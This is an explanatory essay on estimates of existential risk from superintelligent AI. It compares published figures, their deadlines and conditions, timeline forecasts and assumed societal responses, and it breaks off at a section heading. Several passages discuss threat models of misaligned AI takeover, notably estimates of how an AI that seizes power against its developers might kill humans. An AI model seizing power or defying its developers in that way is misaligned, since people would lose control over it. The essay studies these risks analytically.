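# How likely superintelligent AI is to cause an existential catastrophe in the coming decades, and how the estimates depend on timelines and on society's response

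## What the estimates measure and how far apart they are

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI wipes out humanity or leaves it permanently without control over its future. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases. Researchers, executives and forecasters instead give personal probabilities, which range from zero to 99.99%. Much of that gap is real disagreement, mainly about how hard it will be to control systems more capable than their builders, but some of it arises because people are answering different questions.

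One of these probabilities reached the general public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, after three years of model-training research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the attempt to make an AI system's goals match what its developers intend), agreed with Coxon on X the next day. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, also quoted his admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one.

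The post had 9.6 million views when the BBC reported on it, in an article MyJoyOnline republished as *Anthropic safety researcher says more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Hubinger called the risk from existing models low, but he worried about AI that becomes able to improve itself. He was speaking for himself. Financial Express pointed out in *'AI could kill all humans'* that Anthropic has not assigned a 10% probability to extinction.

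That same day, Victoria Derbyshire, presenter of the BBC programme Newsnight, asked Geoffrey Hinton about the figure. Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. Asked whether he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade, he replied, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* He added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, and that it would be very foolish to assume 1%. His statement is weaker than the lower bound Hubinger volunteered, because Hinton only declined to reject a number the interviewer had offered. Hinton also said that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or fewer, as Infobae reported in *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026).

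### The terms and the range

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the work humans can do. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Disempowerment is a permanent loss of human control over the future, with or without mass death. In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over humanity and have goals their developers did not intend. A takeover might not kill everyone, and people could use AI to cause mass death without an AI takeover.

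Insiders usually skip these distinctions and speak of p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected several such figures for Axios and warned that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, published another list a week later. The lowest figure, 0%, is from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and appears in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. The dates below are when the reports were published; some of the figures are older.

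| Who | Figure | Outcome as reported | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom" | none | Scribner, 9 September 2026 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | over 95% | extinction | none | Shendruk, 16 September 2026 |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | over 80% | extinction | none | Shendruk, 16 September 2026 |
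| Elon Musk | around 20% | "doom" | none | Scribner, 9 September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | catastrophic outcome | none | Scribner, 9 September 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | all humans killed | ten years | CBS News, 9 September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | all humans killed | ten years | NDTV, September 2026 |
| Jensen Huang | 0% | AI destroys the world | 2030 | NDTV Profit, September 2026 |

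Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no percentage, but he said on X that doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

### Four things a number needs

Readers can compare two of these figures only if they know what outcome each one covers, by what date, under what condition, and how it assumes companies and governments will respond to the danger. Most rows of the table give one or two of these four details.

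Sources disagree about which outcome Amodei's 10–25% estimate refers to. Scribner gave it as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, and International Business Times, in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), as the chance of civilizational catastrophe. Shendruk lists the same range under p(doom), which she defines as human extinction. Civilization can collapse without humans going extinct, so her version makes Amodei sound more pessimistic than the other two do. Amodei's range, Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure and Yudkowsky's near-certainty cover at least three claims: extinction within ten years, civilizational catastrophe at no stated date, and extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI. International Business Times nevertheless described them as "different numbers on the same claim".

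News reports misstate deadlines even more easily. Hubinger's "next decade" ends in September 2036. Shendruk quoted him correctly but a few paragraphs later wrote of a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". She may have combined his statement with Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which NDTV Profit reported in *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). The News International, in *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), printed two versions of Hubinger's deadline, with "within the decade" under the headline and "within the next decade" in the text.

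The slip is not a small one. If the yearly risk were constant, more than 10% by the end of 2030 would mean more than 20% by September 2036, about double what Hubinger claimed. (The yearly risk is surely not constant, since it depends on when superintelligence arrives.)

Hinton has also described his figure in different ways. On CNN in August 2026 he gave 10–20% and called any such number a gut feeling, according to Scribner. In September he told NDTV that the range was for catastrophic harm. In October he told the Guardian that it was the chance of extinction over the coming decades, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). These answers are consistent if he thinks most of the danger comes early. But he also told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything and wanted to convey that something extremely grave has a real chance of happening. He said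 nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. On that reading, his numbers don't imply a precise deadline.

Huang puts the chance of destruction by 2030 at 0%, while Hinton puts it at 10–20% over several decades. These figures are compatible because they cover different periods, but the two men do disagree. Huang dismissed Hinton's estimate as unscientific on The Ezra Klein Show, as Geo News reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026).

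The size of an estimate depends heavily on what it is conditional on. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. That claim is conditional on someone building it, and leaves open how likely that is. Suppose a person thinks superintelligence would have a 95% chance of causing extinction if built, but also sees a 50% chance that governments will permanently prevent it from being built. Her overall probability of extinction from superintelligence is then 47.5%. She could accurately report either number, so a list of p(doom) values that omits their conditions can make the same view look like two different ones.

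The 48% is an all-things-considered estimate, averaged over everything she thinks may happen, including how society responds. A reader who takes such a figure for the risk if nobody acts will underestimate that risk. Journalists can invite the same mistake by adding a condition to an estimate. Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, kept the ten years in the headline, but the article's summary gives Hubinger's figure as a 10% chance "in the future — without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post, as CBS News quoted it, puts the chance at "more than" 10% within ten years and doesn't mention an absence of safeguards.

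### One forecaster, several answers

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said that his p(doom) depends on how the question is defined. His unconditional estimate was about 35% for misaligned AI takeover and about 50% for something going catastrophically wrong in the course of AI development. The second figure includes misaligned takeover and authoritarian power grabs. It excludes takeover by an AI that turns out reasonable, and any concentration of power that later disperses or ends up in decent hands. He gave no date for either figure.

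In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt discusses how many people would die if AIs took over. Takeover there means that AIs seize effectively all power while egregiously defying their developers' intentions and without being controlled by any other human group. The definition excludes AIs that gain this power by trading for it in deals they then largely honour.

Greenblatt thinks an AI with all the power and no reason to keep humans alive would probably kill everyone as a by-product of industrial expansion, for instance by boiling the oceans. But he estimates that sparing humans would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so a tiny motive would often be enough. He thinks some such motive is perhaps 85% likely, either because the AI cares slightly about humans or because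 other powerful beings, including aliens, would reward it for sparing humans. He gives around a 20% chance that a small motive fails to save people, for example because the AI is impatient or in a race with other AIs.

After some adjustments he arrives at 15% for extinction through industrial expansion. AIs that actively want to kill people add about 4 points, and killing in the course of the takeover itself adds roughly 5. The total comes to about 25% for extinction, given takeover, with about half of all living people dying in expectation. Multiply the 25% by the 35% chance of takeover and the result is about 9% for extinction by this route. (The multiplication assumes that Greenblatt meant the same thing by takeover on both occasions.)

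So the same man can truthfully say 50%, 35% or 9%.

The last of these is the most sensitive to disputed assumptions. A commenter on the fatalities post agreed with much of the reasoning but put the chance that AIs would care about humans even a little at no more than 10–15%. If AIs that do not care kill everyone, as Greenblatt expects, the probability of extinction given takeover rises to at least 85%, and the 9% becomes about 30% even if the probability of takeover stays the same. Greenblatt does not think this dispute should change what people do, since humans who survive a takeover have still lost control of the future. That is a fair reason not to dwell on it when setting priorities, but the dispute still matters to a newspaper reader who has just learned that AI might "kill all humans".

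Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who then ran the Alignment Research Center, had made the same point in 2023 by publishing separate probabilities for different outcomes. He put the chance of AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 points of this, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for 9. His broadest figure was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years. This is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia.

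These were all-things-considered estimates, and they assumed that people would try to prevent the worst outcomes. Christiano said his 15% would be more like 50% if no one tried to avoid takeover. He also warned readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, because he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

| Outcome | Greenblatt | Christiano, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The future goes irreversibly or catastrophically wrong | about 50% | 46% |
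| AI takeover | about 35% | 22% |
| Share of people expected to die through takeover | about 18% (arithmetic) | about 11% |
| Extinction through takeover | about 9% (arithmetic) | no figure |
| Most people die, from takeover or other causes | no figure | 20% |

The two figures in each row are fairly close, given how rough both sets of numbers are, but the largest figure in each column is more than four times the smallest.

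Hubinger's "more than 10%" is an estimate of extinction, so the closest comparison is Greenblatt's 9%. Greenblatt sets no date for a takeover and counts any extinction it causes within the following 300 years. Hubinger allows ten years for both the takeover and the extinction. Unless Greenblatt sees a substantial chance of extinction by routes other than takeover, Hubinger is more pessimistic about human survival, although Greenblatt would appear at 50% and Hubinger at 10% in a list of p(doom) values.

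## How the arrival date changes an estimate

Because Hubinger's figure has a ten-year limit, it depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If AGI is twenty years away, AI probably won't kill everyone by September 2036, however dangerous it turns out to be later. Greenblatt's 35% has no deadline, so a later arrival would lower it only if the extra years made the world safer.

A forecaster can build the arrival date into an estimate by dividing the future into periods that don't overlap. For each period she multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance of catastrophe if it does, and she adds up the products:

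P(catastrophe) = Σ P(AGI arrives in period t) × P(catastrophe | AGI arrives in period t)

The Σ means "add up over all periods" and the vertical bar means "given that". The first factor is the timeline. The second is a conditional estimate that depends on what the forecaster believes about alignment, competition between companies and government action.

An earlier arrival date for AGI can raise an estimate of catastrophe in two ways. If AGI is dangerous at all, more of the risk falls before any given deadline, as a matter of arithmetic. People also have less time to prepare, which may make the risk itself larger, though this is an empirical claim that people dispute.

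### A worked example from 2022

Surveys usually ask about the timeline and the risk separately. In *Forecasting thread* (2022), the forecaster Eli Lifland asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how the risk varies with the timeline. He answered the question himself on 15 September 2022, starting from an overall chance of existential catastrophe of about 50%. The table shows his numbers, which he called a very rough translation of his intuitions. It also shows a second set of weights for a much earlier arrival, which is an illustration and not anyone's forecast.

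| AGI arrives | Risk if it does | Lifland's weight | Product | Illustrative weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.8% | 50% | 30% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.4% | 30% | 16.5% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 15% | 7.5% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1% | 5% | 2.25% |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45% | 100% | 56.25% |

The new weights put half the probability on AGI arriving in 2025–2030, where Lifland put 8%, but the total risk estimate rises by less than six percentage points. The part of the estimate that comes from AGI arriving before 2040 more than doubles, from about 21% to about 47%.

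Most of that increase comes from earlier arrival dates. If the risk were 50.45% whenever AGI arrived, the total would stay the same, but the part from AGI before 2040 would still rise from about 19% to about 40%, because the probability that AGI arrives by then rises from 37% to 80%.

With these conditional risks, the total stays between 45% and 65% on any timeline. So two people who give 1% and 90% with no deadline probably disagree about more than dates. Unless one of them doubts that AGI will ever arrive, they must also disagree about how dangerous it is once it does. But two people who give very different figures for the next ten years might disagree only about the timeline.

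The result depends on how steeply the risk falls as arrival gets later, and in Lifland's estimates it falls gently. If a forecaster instead put the risk at 80% for any arrival before 2030, 60% for the 2030s, 40% for 2040–2060 and 20% after that, the same change of weights would raise her total from about 42% to 65%.

The weights in Lifland's table add up to 100%, so the 38% for "after 2060" must include the possibility that AGI never arrives, in which case it can't cause a catastrophe. If a third of that 38% stood for "never", his total would drop by nearly six points, about as much as the whole change of timeline added. A reader asked which definition of AGI he was using, and the thread contains no reply. The table's periods also refer only to when AGI arrives. Lifland told a commenter that he wasn't confident the first misaligned AGI would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe,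 so the 21% from AGI before 2040 is not a 21% chance of catastrophe before 2040.

### Whether more time lowers the risk

Lifland arrived at his gentle slope by considering how humanity might succeed. He gave a 10% chance that alignment turns out fairly easy and common-sense safety work is enough. He gave 20% to success mainly through hard technical work, probably with weaker AIs helping to align stronger ones. He gave another 20% to the same kind of work with strong coordination, which slows development, giving researchers a long time with AIs that are useful to study but too weak to cause a catastrophe.

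If alignment is easy, the arrival date hardly matters. More years probably help if alignment takes hard technical work, since researchers get more done and the field has time to recruit and train people. But elifland said that under some assumptions a longer timeline could mean less time with strong systems. If researchers learn mainly from AIs that are nearly as capable as the dangerous ones, ten extra years with weak AIs may teach them little, and it matters more whether the last stretch before superintelligence takes three months or three years.

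Institutions also need time, because auditors have to learn what to look for, legislatures have to pass laws, and governments that distrust each other have to negotiate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a version of this argument on 12 September 2026, when he called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures can catch up (reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align the automated researchers they may soon build.

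A longer wait may also bring more warning events, meaning serious but survivable AI incidents that could prompt a stronger response. Lifland gave this as his reason for thinking that, on balance, a later date slightly improves the odds of coordination. The number of warnings probably depends less on the length of the wait than on how many capable, imperfect systems people use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Amodei's appeal was a response to several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 involving autonomous AI agents. Fast progress evidently doesn't prevent warnings, but it leaves people less time to act on them.

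There are also reasons to prefer an early arrival. Only a few companies can build the most advanced systems today, and a few companies can reach an agreement more easily than twenty. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump disagreed with it. But the number of competitors can grow quickly. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an automated AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe the finished model. The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that Chinese developers were about seven months behind, so American companies that paused for a year without an agreement covering China could lose their lead even without theft.

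Another argument is about spare computing power. Suppose AI research is stuck for fifteen years on some missing idea while factories keep making chips. Whoever finds the idea can immediately run it on an enormous stock of hardware, and AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it before anyone can react. If the breakthrough came earlier, there would be fewer chips to run it on, and AI would improve more slowly.

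This argument is strongest against a pause that stops AI research but not chip production, and weaker against one that limits both. Recent evidence also weakens the assumption that a shortage of chips would keep AI progress slow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change, and it attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If AI can speed up its own development that much without faster growth in computing power, an early AGI might also improve very quickly.

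One might also prefer AGI to come while developers who worry about safety are in the lead. Lifland raised this in 2022 as a reason to be unsure whether longer timelines help coordination at all, since the leaders of a later race might not care about alignment. But the benefit depends on careful developers using their lead to reduce the risk. Anthropic's models were improving at twice their old pace while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. The request could still have been sincere, because a company that slows down alone may lose its position, but then competition determines the pace even at a company that worries about safety.

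On balance, the case for delay looks stronger. Each argument for an early arrival depends on a further condition, such as rivals being unable to steal the technology or chip supply limiting the pace of progress, and in late 2026 those conditions seem doubtful. But delay helps only if people use the time. A year gained when advanced systems are available for study is probably worth more than a year gained earlier.

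Lifland's table doesn't measure how much delaying AGI would reduce the risk. His 45% is the risk in worlds where AGI arrives after 2060, and those worlds differ from ours in more than the date. AGI may come late because governments agreed to restrict it, an agreement that would itself lower the risk, or because alignment and capability both depend on ideas that took decades to find. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of an election. People who ask whether the economy will decline if the Democrats win usually want to know whether the victory would cause the decline, but a standard conditional forecast doesn't answer that, because a downturn that was already coming might have helped the Democrats win. Similarly, the 15-point difference between Lifland's 60% for 2025–2030 and his 45% for after 2060 could be larger or smaller than the benefit of deliberately postponing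 AGI.

### Where timelines stand in late 2026

Timeline forecasts currently range from next year to the middle of the century, and some of the gap comes from definitions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the slowest of the prominent forecasts. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their accurate record on short-range questions. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote to the same post uses top human performance as the standard instead.) The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before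 2100 that such a system exists and, assuming this happens, gave 2050 as the year.

In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, put the "first general AI system" much earlier, in November 2030. According to a copy of the rules in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the criteria include a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which a single AI system exchanges text, images and audio with human judges who are trying to expose it. A system could pass that test and still fall short of the best professionals in many occupations. The median for a less demanding milestone, "weakly general AI", was September 2027.

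The AI Futures Project, known for its AI 2027 scenario, defines its own milestones. The "superhuman AI researcher" milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather have AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AIs. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Their probabilities for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

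| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Expected arrival | Assumes no deliberate slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 | No such condition stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | No such condition stated |
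| Metaculus | October 2026 | General AI | Median November 2030; middle half March 2028 to October 2036 | No such condition stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Yes |

Different definitions help explain why Metaculus users give an earlier date than the expert panel. They don't explain the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project, whose top-expert-dominating AI is if anything harder to achieve than the panel's AGI. The panel's numbers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (25% of 80%). The panel and the project disagree about how fast AI will progress, although the panel answered half a year earlier and may have allowed for regulation or other slowdowns.

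The panel may prove too cautious on one near-term question. METR measures how long a software task, in human working time, an AI can complete with 80% reliability. The median expert thought the best result by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left. Even a final result well above 3.4 hours would be weak evidence about 2050, since a system could handle long software tasks well before it outperformed professionals in every other occupation.

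A weakness of the AI Futures Project's forecasts is that they change quickly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slight further changes. The jump to 2027 came less than three months later.

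Small changes in the inputs to the August method can move the arrival date by several months. The simplest version tracks "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the automated-coder stage. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the AI Futures Project derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the date becomes late 2027. The group acknowledges that those employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

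METR's study of Anthropic was the largest reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI progress had been 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Under their own model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They responded with several new extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in 2027 and one in mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods rely heavily on data about Anthropic, taken from either METR's estimate or the company's own reports.

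According to Infobae, METR said the true overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. If the true figure is near 1.3, much of the case for moving the forecasts to 2027 disappears. METR also said the estimate could be too low if automation spreads to more research tasks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

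Other forecasters have also changed their minds repeatedly. Among those tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, nearly everyone who revised a forecast during 2025 moved it later, and everyone who revised one between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The median forecast on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was June 2033 at the end of October 2025 and November 2030 a year later, so the expected wait fell from more than seven and a half years to about four. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of experts and concluded that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

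Even forecasts from a single website can be hard to reconcile. Metaculus users expect weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence about 28 months after it. That would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before they expect the first general AI system. The comparison is rough, because medians don't strictly add up like this and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, against about 1,900 for general AI. Vague milestones are also part of the problem. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, an essay about these forecasts, warned that such milestones become less useful as they get close. The person who replied agreed that they were vague but offered no more precise replacement.

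### What the dates imply for a ten-year estimate

Hubinger's "more than 10%" within ten years implies very different levels of risk from AGI on these timelines. The Metaculus timeline gives about a 75% chance of AGI by October 2036, so a 10% chance of extinction by then requires a risk of only about 13% if AGI arrives in time. The expert panel's timeline gives a chance below 20% by that date, so the same 10% requires a risk above 50%. Both calculations assume that extinction would require AGI and would follow it within the decade.

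A short timeline alone doesn't produce a high risk estimate. Metaculus users, who expect AGI around 2030, give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after it arrives. With a risk that low, moving the arrival date by twenty years changes the total risk by less than one percentage point. The 1% deserves little weight, because only 168 people answered the question and none could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. Still, it is consistent to expect AGI soon and also think humanity will almost certainly survive.

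The newest timeline and Lifland's old risk figures rest on different assumptions about society's response, so they can't simply be multiplied together. Multiplying the 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 by his 60% risk for 2025–2030 gives 21–39%. But the November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, whereas Lifland's 60%, from 2022, left room for a coordinated slowdown to prevent the catastrophe. Without that possibility, his risk figure would have to be higher. In August, the AI Futures Project acknowledged the same confusion in its own forecasts. Its documentation had implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none.

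## Why some estimates count on a response and others do not

Besides slowing AI down, people might respond to the risk by spending more on safety research, testing models harder before release, passing laws, or banning superintelligence. A forecaster has to decide how much of this response to include in her estimate. If she doesn't say what she decided, a disagreement with other forecasters about how people will respond can look like a disagreement about AI.

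### Three baselines

Some estimates give the risk if nobody makes any further effort to reduce it. Others assume that one particular group makes no further effort while everyone else continues working on it. Still others include whatever response the forecaster expects.

In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risks, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 10. This estimate counts on the response he expected from society. He wrote that his figures "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together" and take the risks very seriously. His estimates would have been "substantially higher" under business as usual, with concern and resources staying at then-current levels.

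Ord compared humanity's situation to Russian roulette. Humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, but he thinks it will remove one before pulling the trigger. One bullet in six chambers matches his estimate of about 1 in 6 for all existential risks combined, so two bullets would mean about 1 in 3, and the response he expects halves the total risk. If it also halves the risk from AI, his 10% estimate for AI would be about 20% without that response, though it could easily reduce AI risk by a larger or smaller factor.

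Ord said that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so a doubling is well within his margin of error. It is also unclear which dangers the 10% covers. Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) points out that "unaligned AI" might or might not include an AI that faithfully serves a malicious owner. If it does, a response that only improves alignment would leave part of the risk in place, because it would not stop a dictator with an obedient AI.

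Rohin Shah's best-known estimate assumes no additional work by longtermists, people who give great weight to humanity's long-run future. In August 2019, researchers from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed Shah, who was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. One of them asked how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah said 80 to 90%, then settled on roughly 90%, although it felt overconfident to him. The summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* is more exact. It gives a 90% chance that, even if current longtermists do nothing more, AI won't cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", which means pursuing a goal that conflicts with what humans want.

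Shah's estimate assumed that people would try to make AI safe. He expected AI researchers to fix the causes of safety problems instead of patching the symptoms, and he expected the institutions building AI to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. But Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, shortened the claim to a 90% chance that AI will be safe "without additional intervention", which a reader could easily take to mean that no one needs to do anything.

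When a reader listed the different wordings in the comments on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Shah chose the one about longtermists as the best. He also said he might have answered 80% or 95% at another time of day.

Christiano put the chance of takeover by AI that humans build at 15%, rising to about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. If that lack of effort continued forever, he thought takeover would eventually be 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first. But he had trouble defining this scenario and doubted that it was fully coherent, because companies that want a good product will do some safety work anyway, and it is hard to separate their voluntary measures from regulation.

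Christiano's no-effort world is also harsher than Ord's business as usual, which assumes people continue the effort they were already making. Business as usual changes with the date, because someone who assumes effort stays at its 2026 level includes everything people have added since Ord wrote.

| Baseline | Effort assumed | Forecaster | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | None | Christiano, 2023 | About 50% for takeover by AI that humans build |
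| Business as usual | Stays at the 2020 level | Ord, 2020 | "Substantially higher" than 10% for existential catastrophe |
| One group adds nothing | Everyone's except further work by longtermists | Shah, 2019 | About 10% for extinction through adversarial AI |
| Expected response | Whatever the forecaster thinks people will do | Ord, 2020 | About 10% for existential catastrophe within a hundred years |
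| Expected response | Whatever the forecaster thinks people will do | Christiano, 2023 | 15% for takeover by AI that humans build |

Ord and Shah both estimate the risk at 10%, but Ord's estimate accounts for the efforts of everyone he expects to act, while Shah's leaves out the work of longtermists. Aird's public database of existential-risk estimates also lists about 5% for Shah among its mostly unconditional figures. Taken at face value, Shah's two figures imply that longtermists' work would halve the risk. This is at most weak evidence, because Aird warned that the 5% was his own reading of comments Shah may not have meant literally.

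### How the response enters the calculation

The simplest way to include the response is to divide the future into two cases, one in which people respond strongly and one in which they respond weakly:

P(catastrophe) = P(strong) × P(catastrophe | strong) + P(weak) × P(catastrophe | weak)

Suppose the risk is 10% with a strong response and 50% with a weak one. A forecaster who gives the strong response a 30% chance would put the total risk at 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50%, or 38%. With the same two conditional risks, a forecaster who gives the strong response a 10% chance would report 46%, and one who gives it a 90% chance would report 14%. The last two would be far apart on a list of p(doom) values, even though they agree on how dangerous AI is under each response and disagree only about how likely each response is.

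People can also give the same overall estimate while disagreeing about AI. Someone who thinks the risk is 15% with a weak response and 5% with a strong one, and who sees only a 10% chance of a strong response, also reports 14%. She thinks a strong response would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, while the person who reached 14% by trusting governments thinks it would lower the risk by 40.

The overall risk always lies between the risk if society responds and the risk if it doesn't, so assumptions about the response can't explain every gap between forecasters. Aird's database includes James Fodor's 2020 reply to Ord, which estimates a 0.05% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years. Ord already counts on a response in his 10% estimate, and only a nearly perfect one could bring the risk down to 0.05%. Fodor considered just one route to catastrophe,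 which explains some of the difference, but he and Ord must also disagree about the danger itself.

A reader who replied to Christiano in 2023 divided the question in a similar way. The reader put the risk of extinction, takeover or disempowerment above 95% if AI governance is absent or mostly ineffective, and treated the chance that society reacts correctly as a separate estimate. That chance is much harder to judge because it depends on how people behave all over the world. The reader gave no number for it, but had become more pessimistic after the response to COVID and the growing race between AI companies, and slightly more hopeful after some of the reactions to an open letter about AI. If the risk is 95% without an effective response and zero with one, Christiano's 22% implies that an effective response is about 77% likely.

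Christiano thought the gap between his 50% and the reader's 95% reflected a real disagreement, because he had very little idea how hard it would be to avoid takeover. But the two estimates also assume different responses. The reader later explained that the 95% assumes people try something and it isn't enough. An estimate that assumes the response fails will be high almost by definition. Christiano's 50% assumes no effort, and it includes futures in which the problem is so easy that none is needed.

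Conditional risks can mislead about the effect of a response, as they can about the effect of delay, because danger can itself prompt a response. Suppose a strong response always halves the risk. In half of possible futures, alignment is hard, and the risk is 80% with a weak response and 40% with a strong one. In the other half, alignment is easy, and the risk is 4% with a weak response and 2% with a strong one. Frightening incidents lead to a strong response in half of the hard futures but only a tenth of the easy ones. The overall risk is then about 34% given a strong response and 31% given a weak one. A strong response appears to raise the risk, even though it halves the risk in every future, because strong responses occur mostly in futures where alignment is hard.

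### Reasons to leave the response out

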